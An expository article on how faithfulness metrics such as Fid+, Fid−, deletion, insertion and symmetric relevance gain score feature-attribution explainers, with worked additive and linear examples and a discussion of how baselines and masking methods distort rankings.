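# Faithfulness metrics for feature-attribution explainers: recovering the true ranking of explainers and the size of the true explanation

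## Scoring explainers by removing features

A feature-attribution method, or explainer, explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring each component of the input for its importance to the output. The components may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review, the time steps of a sensor recording or the edges of a graph. People use the scores as evidence about why the model made the prediction. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis is based on medically relevant parts of a scan, and US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan.

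Explainers often contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Anyone relying on an explainer therefore needs to know how faithful it is. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input.

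People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. A heatmap that highlights the road under a car looks wrong to a person, but the classifier may have recognized the car by the road, in which case the heatmap is faithful. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that a viewer cannot tell whether a strange heatmap comes from a bad explainer or a bad model, and that there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with. Evaluators therefore remove the parts of the input that the explainer named and measure how the prediction changes. If the explainer was right, the prediction should get worse.

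The idea is simple but has many versions. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations of all kinds, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and concluded that the field still has no standard protocol.

### From scores to a mask

Let f be a trained classifier and x an input with n components. The explainers considered here are post-hoc, meaning they analyze f without changing it. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainer as two steps. A score function gives each component a nonnegative importance, and a mask function turns the scores into a mask m of n zeros and ones, with ones marking the components in the explanation. The componentwise product x⊙m keeps the explanation and sets the other components to zero, while x − x⊙m removes the explanation and keeps the rest.

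The explanation size, s, is the number of ones in the mask. An evaluator can fix s in advance and keep the s top-scored components, or keep every component whose score exceeds a threshold, so that s varies by input. Either way, the mask discards much of the information in the scores. With s fixed, only the order of the scores matters, so scoring two pixels 0.9 and 0.1 has the same effect as scoring them 0.51 and 0.49.

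Five explainers come up repeatedly in this literature. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each input component, usually ignoring its sign, to measure how much the score changes when that component changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle from the heatmap. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real input, then multiplies each component's sum by the difference between its real and reference values. Grad-CAM, made for convolutional image networks, adds up one layer's feature maps, weighting each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give each feature the average change in output when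 it is added to the features before it, over all possible orders. Computing them exactly takes 2ⁿ evaluations for n features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice people estimate them by sampling.

### Fid+ and Fid−

The two scores at the center of this subject come from work on graph networks, where they go by the name of fidelity. For a test set of N inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ and masks mᵢ, Zheng and colleagues define them as

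Fid+ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − 1(f(xᵢ − xᵢ⊙mᵢ) = yᵢ) ]

Fid− = (1/N) Σᵢ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − 1(f(xᵢ⊙mᵢ) = yᵢ) ]

where 1(·) equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. Fid+ is the accuracy the model loses when the explanation is removed, and higher is better. Fid− is the accuracy it loses when only the explanation is left, and lower is better.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. If it gets 300 right with the top 10% of pixels blanked out, Fid+ is 0.60. If it gets 850 right with only those pixels, Fid− is 0.05. Fid+ cannot exceed 0.90 here, because the model cannot lose more accuracy than it had. An image that the model originally got wrong contributes 0, or −1 if removing pixels makes its answer correct. This is one way for both scores to become negative.

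Researchers interpret Fid+ and Fid− as tests of necessity and sufficiency, respectively. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) calls an explanation necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation is removed, which puts Fid+ near 1, and sufficient if the explanation produces the original prediction by itself, which puts Fid− near 0.

Published versions differ in what they subtract. The formulas above count only changes of verdict, so a removal that lowers the model's confidence in the right class from 0.99 to 0.55 may not affect the score. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by much the same group, uses the change in the label's probability, which captures that drop. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which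 covers models that predict from database tables, defines Fid+ as the absolute shift in the prediction. Removing a column that had been holding the prediction back therefore raises the explainer's score as much as removing one that had been supporting it. That is reasonable if "important" means "influential in either direction", but misleading if the user wants reasons for the verdict.

All of the versions give the best possible score to an explainer that names the whole input, because removing everything destroys the prediction and keeping everything preserves it. In the graph paper, Zheng and colleagues call this limitation inherent and say that their own improved metrics do not remove it. The practical remedy is to compare explainers only at equal explanation sizes. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does this,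 and it uses the scores only to compare explainers under a shared procedure, without claiming that any given score is good in itself. It is also cautious because an input with parts missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

### The same test under other names

Researchers on images and on text arrived at nearly the same measurements separately, and their vocabulary is still in use. The image version goes back to Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They ordered the regions of an image by heatmap score and destroyed them one after another, most relevant first (MoRF), recording the class score after each step. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

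AOPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A good ordering makes the score fall early, so a larger AOPC is better. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9×9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of the picture, with random noise. They repeated this ten times per image, using 5,040 images from each of three collections. They also scored a random ordering as a baseline, and on one of the collections gradient saliency scored below it.

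Least relevant first (LeRF) removes components in the opposite order, so a good ordering keeps the score high for as long as possible. After s removals, MoRF leaves the same input that Fid+ uses at size s, and LeRF leaves the input that Fid− uses at size s once all but s components have been removed.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) named their versions deletion and insertion in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the class-probability curve, where a lower score is better. Insertion starts with an image with its detail removed, restores the most important pixels first, and measures the same area, but a higher score is better.

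For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness as the fall in the predicted class's probability when the words of the explanation are deleted, and sufficiency as the fall when only those words remain. The name "sufficiency" can confuse newcomers, because a low score means that the explanation is sufficient. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps "sufficiency" but calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity".

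| Metric | What the evaluator removes | What the evaluator records | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | the top s components | loss of accuracy | higher |
| MoRF with AOPC | top components, step by step | average drop in class score | higher |
| Deletion | top components, step by step | area under the probability curve | lower |
| Comprehensiveness | the words of the explanation | drop in probability | higher |
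| Fid− | all but the top s | loss of accuracy | lower |
| LeRF | bottom components, step by step | drop in class score | lower |
| Insertion | everything, then restores the top first | area under the probability curve | higher |
| Sufficiency | all but the words of the explanation | drop in probability | lower |

DeYoung and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that justify each answer, and found that an explainer can agree with these markings without being faithful to the model. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, attention weights (which set how much a language model draws on each word) matched the markings of medical readers far better than random scores did, at 0.506 against 0.014 out of a maximum of 1. But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, so deleting the words they ranked highest made almost no difference to the model's output. The model performed poorly on this dataset,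 which makes the result weaker evidence, but a milder version of the same pattern appeared on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the model had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). There, attention reached a comprehensiveness of 0.105, only slightly above the 0.081 of random scores. LIME, an explainer that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the input, reached 0.437.

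### One number per explainer, and one per metric

All of these scores depend on s, and the right value is usually unknown. DeYoung and colleagues first set it to the average number of words that people had marked, which makes a test meant to avoid human judgment depend on it. They then also averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. In the F-Fidelity paper, Zheng and colleagues compute the scores at 19 sizes, from 5% to 95% of the input in steps of 5%.

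The scores plotted against size form a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, in effect the average score over all sizes. This number can sometimes be interpreted directly. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27, which they interpret to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer detects the bird at all. However, the areas do not show whether two curves cross.

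Areas rank explainers. To judge a metric, an evaluator needs to compare the ranking it produces with some other ranking, and the usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With six explainers, a metric that swaps two neighbors and gets everything else right scores 0.94. The sign needs watching. If the reference list orders explainers from best to worst by how much noise they contain, a flawless Fid+ has a correlation of −1 with it, since more noise should mean a lower Fid+.

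Zheng and colleagues calculate ρ in two ways. Their macro correlation ranks the explainers by area and makes a single comparison. Their micro correlation makes a comparison at each size and averages the results, so a metric that gets the order wrong at small sizes scores lower even if its ranking by area is correct.

### What a true ranking could be

The F-Fidelity paper's theoretical standard for the true ranking of explainers is the distance between two probability distributions. These are the label's distribution given the full input, P(Y|X), and its distribution given only the explanation, P(Y|X⊙M). The paper uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For example, if the full photograph makes "cat" 90% likely and "dog" 10%, and the explanation alone makes them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.3. The best explainer of size s minimizes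 the average distance while keeping at most s components on average.

Nobody can compute this for real data, because it requires the true probability of every label given any fragment of any image, which a finite dataset does not provide. Fid+ and Fid− approximate it by using the trained model's output on the fragment in place of the true probability, on the assumption that the two are close.

There is also a conceptual gap, because Zheng and colleagues define P as the distribution of the data, whereas faithfulness is about the model. They separate the two in their graph paper, where a task is explainable if a small subgraph carries nearly all the information about the true label, and a classifier is explainable if a small subgraph carries nearly all the information about the classifier's output. Neither implies the other. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly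 explainable even if the task is not.

They also prove that the two notions converge when the classifier is accurate. Suppose it errs with probability at most ε, and the explanation leaves at most ζ of information about its output in the rest of the graph. Then the rest of the graph holds at most ζ + h(ε) + ε log(K − 1) of information about the true label, where K is the number of classes and h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). The proof also assumes that a subgraph that explains one graph explains any other graph containing it. With two classes, the last term vanishes and the label carries at most one bit. The h(ε) term is then only 0.08 bits at an error rate of 1%, but 0.47 bits at 10%, nearly half the maximum, which makes the guarantee much weaker. The data-based ideal is therefore a fair standard for faithfulness when the model is very accurate, but a doubtful one when it is mediocre.

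Researchers can't obtain the true ranking of explainers, so they construct cases in which the order is known. They may add increasing amounts of noise to a reasonable explainer, so that the less noisy versions should rank higher. Or they may use data with a known cause, such as graphs whose label depends on a planted pattern of edges, and rank explanations by how many edges they would have to add or delete to match the pattern. The planted pattern determines the label, but the trained model may not rely on it.

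### An additive model

The simplest model with a known explanation is a weighted sum. In this example, the model has five features, each equal to 1, with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and removing a feature sets it to zero. The full output is 15, and removing a feature lowers it by that feature's weight, regardless of which others have already been removed. The correct order, from most to least important, is therefore features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and Shapley values would all give this order.

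Explainers A and B are both flawed. Explainer A orders the features 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, which puts the top feature first and reverses the rest. Explainer B orders them 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, which puts the three strongest features first but in the wrong order. The table gives the total drop in output as the features are removed.

| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
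| Explainer B | 4 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Correct order | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Random order, on average | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Explainer A is ahead when one feature is removed, and B is ahead when two, three or four are removed. When all five are removed, the explainers must tie. An evaluator who tests only the top feature therefore reports that A is more faithful, while one who tests the top three reports that B is, even though neither has made a mistake.

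The area goes to B. Over sizes 1 to 4 the drops add up to 30 for A, 37 for B and 40 for the correct order. They also add up to 30 for a random order, so by area an explainer that has found the most important feature does exactly as well as one that guesses. This agrees with a general result of Hama and colleagues, that in an additive model the area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends averages zero over random orderings. Spearman's ρ between each explainer's order and the correct one comes to 0 for A and 0.7 for B, the same picture again. (The match is exact because the weights are evenly spaced.)

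Counting only changes of verdict would hide some differences between the explainers. If the model answers "yes" as long as the output stays above 8.5, B's removals change the answer to "no" at size 2 and A's do so at size 3. B is then ahead at size 2, and the two tie at every other size, including size 1, where A previously led.

Two explainers' scores can cross even under the ideal criterion, because it also depends on explanation size, so the crossing here is not a fault of the metric. Unless one explainer is at least as good as the other at every size, their true ranking is incomplete until we choose a size or decide to average across sizes. Knowing how many features matter would help with that choice, and a theorem published with F-Fidelity gives conditions under which that number can be determined from the score curve.

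### Sufficiency against necessity

In the additive model, removing the explanation and keeping only the explanation rank explainers the same way at any given explanation size, because the two losses always add up to 15. For example, removing A's top two features lowers the output by 6, and keeping only those two lowers it by 9. Hama and colleagues show that ordering features by Shapley value is the best possible order for these tests in additive models and in models such as logistic regression that apply an increasing function to a weighted sum. It is not the best order in general, because features can interact.

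Fid+ and Fid− can disagree even when there are only two features. Suppose the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, and represents the probability of the predicted class. Setting a feature to zero again stands for removing it. If an explainer names only x₁, then keeping x₁ and removing x₂ leaves the output at 1, so Fid− is 0 and the explanation counts as perfect. Removing x₁ instead also leaves the output at 1, because x₂ is still 1, so Fid+ is 0 and the same explanation counts as worthless. Real inputs often contain such duplicates, as when a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful" or a photograph has two dogs in it.

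*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) puts the distinction in terms of logic. S is sufficient for N if N follows whenever S holds, and N is necessary for S if S fails whenever N does. In the model that needs only one of the two features, x₁ is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. In the model that multiplies the two features, x₁ is necessary but not sufficient. Removing either feature from the product brings the output to zero, and so does keeping either one alone, so naming x₁ is perfect by Fid+ and worthless by Fid−. The Shapley values are ½ and ½ in both models, so a user can't tell from the ranking whether the model needs both features or only one.

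The conflict can also reverse a ranking. Suppose we add a third feature, also equal to 1, so that the output is max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃ = 1.4. One explanation consists of x₁ and another of x₃. Keeping only x₁ lowers the output by 0.4 and keeping only x₃ lowers it by 1, so x₁ is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing x₁ leaves the output unchanged and removing x₃ lowers it by 0.4, so x₃ is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent when some model, input and pair of explanations produce such a reversal, and they prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

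No single ordering of the three features is best on both deletion and insertion curves. The best deletion order removes both duplicates first, because the output drops sharply only when both are gone. For insertion, restoring x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is in place, so x₃ should come second. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives the deletion order. An explainer that reports exact Shapley values therefore scores worse on insertion than one that lists x₃ second, but not because it is less faithful.

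Effects of this kind appear in published comparisons. In *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a version of the explainer tuned for sufficiency had lower Fid− than a version tuned for necessity, as expected. GNNExplainer, which searches for sufficient subgraphs, was the strongest competitor on one dataset because of its extremely low Fid−. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related pattern on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where sharply concentrated heatmaps did better on deletion and spread-out ones did better on insertion. A ranking based on one kind of metric therefore partly reflects which question each explainer was designed to answer.

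Some evaluators combine the two scores into one. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, so that higher is better for both parts. A harmonic mean is zero if either part is zero, so naming one of two duplicates earns 0, the lowest possible score, even though that explanation reproduces the prediction perfectly. Zheng and colleagues, in the graph paper, also consider the plain difference, Fid+ minus Fid−. In the two-feature model, this gives 0 for naming one duplicate, 1 for naming both, and −1 for naming a feature the model ignores. The difference distinguishes a partial answer from a wrong one, but the evaluator's choice of formula still determines how much a missing duplicate is penalized.

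## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

The additive examples above removed a feature by setting it to zero. Most real models also need a replacement value, because they accept only complete inputs. A convolutional network, for example, applies its filters to a full grid of pixels, so an evaluator who removes part of a photograph has to fill that region with something. The usual replacements, called baselines, are black, the average color of the dataset, random noise and a blurred copy of the region.

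The filled-in image is often unlike anything the model saw in training, which makes it an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. When the score drops, the evaluator can't tell how much of the drop comes from the missing information and how much from the image being unusual. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the second effect can be. The researchers blacked out random 16×16-pixel patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and classified them with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As more patches were removed, the predictions drifted toward "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and the network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image removed, its predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

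Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but changes the label to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant regions, although the tumor is still visible. One can measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and on whole ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a model predicts "healthy" for 50% of whole scans and 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.53 bits.

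The bias can hide the differences between explainers. Jain and colleagues removed the top patches from ResNet-50's input images according to four explanations: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a different kind of network, and a random one. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports that removing random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most salient regions first, because scattered squares look like a crossword and a salient region is usually one solid block. A deletion test on that network could therefore rank a random heatmap above an accurate one.

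### One linear model, two baselines

The correct order for removing features depends on the baseline even in a linear model, which has no out-of-distribution problem because it applies the same rule to every input. For example, weights of 1 and 3 and the input (4, 1) give an output of 7. Replacing feature i with the baseline value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

| Baseline | Drop from replacing feature 1 | Drop from replacing feature 2 | Correct first removal |
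|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | feature 1 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | feature 2 |

Both answers are valid. Suppose the model scores loan applicants, and the typical applicant has the values (3, 0). The zero baseline compares the applicant being explained with someone whose features are all zero, and feature 1 matters most. The other baseline compares the applicant with a typical one, and feature 1 hardly matters, because the applicant's value of 4 is close to the typical value of 3.

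Some explainers have their own baseline. Integrated Gradients gives scores of 4 and 3 with the reference (0, 0), and 1 and 3 with the reference (3, 0). Gradient saliency gives the weights, 1 and 3, either way. An evaluator who replaces removed features with zeros will therefore rank Integrated Gradients with a zero reference above saliency, while one who replaces them with the values in (3, 0) will rank saliency higher.

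A metric can replace removed features with the explainer's own baseline or with a different one. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that an explanation makes sense in the context of its baseline, and that scoring it against another one can bias the result. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) instead fills with the training set's mean color, so that the metric doesn't share the black baseline of classical Integrated Gradients. Using the explainer's own baseline seems right for checking a single explainer, but it doesn't work for ranking explainers with different baselines, since each would be tested with a different fill.

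### Rankings under eleven baselines

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured the effect on real networks. They applied more than 15 explainers to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 validation images with eleven different baselines. Five baselines were flat colors: zero, a random color, the mean and median of the dataset, and the mean of the image itself. Two were noise, uniform and normal. Two shuffled pixels, one across the whole image and the other within a small area. The last two scrambled the image's spatial frequencies, one changing their magnitudes and the other their phases.

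The deletion ranking changed so much with the baseline that an evaluator could favor a particular explainer by choosing the baseline. Deletion rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolution. The insertion ranking was much steadier over 14,000 explanations on the ResNet50, and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

Picard and colleagues also state two propositions about linear models, to show that the instability does not come from deep networks alone. In the first, removal sets a feature to zero. Let uᵢ be the i-th feature removed, out of d. Adding up the outputs after each removal gives

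Deletion = constant − Σᵢ (d − i + 1) · x_uᵢ · w_uᵢ

The first feature removed is missing from all d outputs and the last from only one, so the score is lowest when features are removed in descending order of value times weight. Four explainers produce this order on a linear model and are therefore optimal: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature). The printed proof omits the minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

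The second proposition is wrong as stated. It defines removal as adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature, and claims that saliency and SmoothGrad, which order features by weight alone, get the lowest deletion score. But the noise averages +½, so disturbing a feature raises the expected output by half its weight, and the lowest score comes from disturbing the lowest-weight feature first. In the two-feature example, saliency's order gives expected outputs of 8.5 and 9, a total of 17.5, while the reverse order gives 7.5 and 9, a lower total of 16.5. The same error affects the corollary for insertion. The proposition would hold if the noise were subtracted. The experiments also used a different operation, replacing pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. On a linear model, replacing a feature with noise has the same expected effect as replacing it with a constant baseline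 equal to the noise's mean.

The error doesn't change the broader conclusion that no single rule can be optimal for both baselines. The best order depends on value times weight under one baseline and on weight alone under the other.

### Why insertion looks stable

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline values. Picard and colleagues suggest that it favors whichever explainer gets the model out of this out-of-distribution (OOD) state in the fewest steps, and that this effect matters more than the choice of baseline. To test this, they gave every intermediate image an OOD score, the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training example. They then marked the steps over which each metric accumulates 80% of its area.

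For insertion, those steps fell mostly on images far from the training data, while for deletion they were few and mostly in distribution. Picard and colleagues report that 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images. They set the 80% cutoff in advance, so the finding indicates where most of the score comes from and is not a measured share. Still, a stable insertion ranking is weak evidence of a correct one.

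A baseline is meant to remove information, measured by the fall in the logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities), while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the existing baselines did both. Those that removed information fastest also moved the images away from the training data fastest. Several baselines also weren't neutral, since ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for images made entirely of baseline values.

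Inpainting, in which a second model generates a plausible replacement, can restore the evidence that the evaluator removed. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the evaluator removes the snow, the inpainting model will probably fill the gap with more snow. The prediction will then stay the same, and a correct explanation will get a bad score.

Picard and colleagues propose building the baseline from the model itself. They search for an image that brings the network's penultimate layer to zero:

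φ* = argmin over φ of ‖ f_ℓ( F⁻¹( r·e^{iφ} ) ) ‖²

Here f_ℓ is the network up to its penultimate layer, r holds the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, φ holds the phases to be found, and F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into pixels. Fixing r keeps the image's statistics natural. If the search succeeds, only the constants in the last layer affect the output. The distance to the training data is also limited, because the nearest training example is then the one with the smallest activations. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, so a black square may be a neutral replacement for one model but not for another.

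This baseline gave a better trade-off than the fixed ones on their two measures, but they did not test whether it ranks explainers correctly. The search can also stop at an image that isn't the best one, and its goal applies to an image made entirely of baseline, whereas most steps of a deletion test cover only part of the photograph.

### Combining the two removal orders

One can also keep the ordinary baselines and change the score. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) builds 40 versions of the removal test from five fillers, four region sizes and two differently trained ResNet50s. It evaluates standard explainers and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF) produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) produced 23.

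They trace much of the disagreement to the area under the curve for a random removal order, R. A steep random curve means that the filler upsets the model wherever it lands. It also limits what the test can detect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best possible explainer can beat guessing by at most R under MoRF, where a low area is good, and by at most 1 − R under LeRF, where a high area is good. A filler that confuses the model therefore leaves MoRF little room to separate good explainers from bad ones. Blücher and colleagues add the two improvements over guessing and call the sum the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

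SRG = (R − MoRF) + (LeRF − R) = LeRF − MoRF

R cancels, and a random explainer scores zero. If both tests use the same baseline, this score also equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. With this score, the 40 versions gave only 7 rankings, which differed only by swaps between neighboring explainers and among the weaker ones. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an explainer that passes the output score backward through the layers, the variance across versions fell from 0.011 under MoRF to 0.0005.

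SRG also shows roughly how much a matching baseline helps. In a test that filled regions by classical inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 when computed with the mean color. The mismatch lowered their score, but they still ranked above the best of the other explainers, LRP, which scored 0.35.

SRG corrects for the overall level of the curves, but not for a baseline that changes which feature matters more. In the linear example with the baseline (0, 0), removing feature 1 leaves an output of 3 and removing feature 2 leaves 4, so an explainer that ranks feature 1 first has an SRG of +1 at the only step where the two removal orders differ. With the baseline (3, 0), the outputs are 6 and 4, and the same explainer gets −2.

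Picard and colleagues found this kind of instability when they computed SRG for 12 explainers under 10 baselines. They judged its rankings to be as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. Their explanation is that Blücher and colleagues had tested no baseline that removes information strongly. The larger number of explainers may also have contributed, since more pairs can swap.

Newer results are a weak test, although they look steadier. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) computed insertion minus deletion for three explainers on ConvNeXt, another convolutional network.

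| Filler | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order never changes, although the gap between RISE and Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM, their own method, to do well on these curves with the same three fillers, so its first place is weak evidence of how SRG would score explainers built some other way.

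### Models that can leave a feature out

Some architectures make the filler unnecessary. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, commonly 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a token that carries its position. Attention layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches. Even with large parts of the image gone, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related one. When they repeated the comparison of four explanations on the transformer, its own LIME explanation clearly beat the other three, and the random one had little effect. Training on images with half the patches removed changed the ResNet's behavior considerably but hardly changed the transformer's, which suggests that the transformer already handled missing patches well.

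Attention masking achieves the same thing without shortening the sequence. *Cloak* (2026), a robotics paper that hides the robot's own hand from its vision model, gives the formula:

Attn = softmax( QKᵀ/√d + A ) V, where A_ij = −∞ if patch j is masked, and 0 otherwise

The term QKᵀ/√d scores how much each patch should draw on every other patch, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting a masked patch's scores to −∞ makes its weights exactly zero, so nothing from it reaches the other patches. Both methods work only on whole patches. If a region covers only part of a patch, the evaluator has to either remove or keep the whole patch. Jain and colleagues dropped any patch that the region touched, while *Cloak* masks a patch if the region covers more than half of it.

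Many evaluators still use a filler where they could do without one. For instance, *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) scores explainers of vision transformers by LeRF minus MoRF and sets the removed patches to zero instead of leaving them out.

### Four ways of masking a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with fillers in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They used a single model, a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested it on 116 scans. They evaluated seven explainers. Two of them, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only the attention weights and give the same map for every class. The other five explain a particular class, and for these they report deletion results under four replacements.

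"Black" and "white" were values of −10 and +10 on a standardized scale, outside the range of any test scan. The third replacement was the scan's darkest value, and the fourth was attention masking. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, with 95% intervals.

| Explainer | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) | 0.476 (0.438–0.514) | 0.409 (0.383–0.435) | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) |
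| Grad-CAM | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) | 0.323 (0.304–0.342) | 0.332 (0.314–0.350) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 (0.340–0.353) | 0.327 (0.311–0.342) | 0.342 (0.327–0.357) | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 (0.346–0.358) | 0.377 (0.362–0.391) | 0.373 (0.358–0.389) | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) |
| GMAR | 0.355 (0.347–0.362) | 0.376 (0.361–0.392) | 0.369 (0.353–0.385) | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) |
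| HiResCAM | 0.358 (0.351–0.366) | 0.388 (0.366–0.410) | 0.383 (0.362–0.403) | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) |

Under black masking, all five explainers do about as well as a random order. Their scores are just above one third, the average confidence of a three-class model that gives the same output for every scan. A few black patches apparently ruin the prediction wherever they are placed. Under attention masking, a random order does far less damage, and all five explainers differ clearly from it.

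The results from Poolpol and colleagues support only a narrower version of their claim that fixed-intensity fillers in general cause the lack of separation. White separates Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout from random, and the darkest value in the scan separates all five explainers. The darkest value may work better because it occurs in real scans.

The study also gives stronger evidence that the replacement affects whether a test can tell explainers apart than that it changes their order. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout trade first place, but their scores never differ by more than 0.010 and their intervals always overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about GMAR under attention masking. Its main results give 0.445 rather than 0.412, although 0.445 is still better than random. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the order of the explainers may not hold for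 a more accurate model.

### Models that cannot

Attention masking works only on transformers and requires access to their internals. Blücher and colleagues note that tree-based models can also omit features internally. In text, an evaluator can delete words outright, but the remaining words may not form a normal sentence.

Removing part of an image is harder with convolutional networks. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which carries the mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, it fills a thin border inside the masked region with the average of the neighboring values, so that the filters don't detect a false edge, and it discards outputs that depend only on the masked region. Unlike token dropping, it works on single pixels. With this method, ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each image's patches removed at random,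 though transformers were still more robust.

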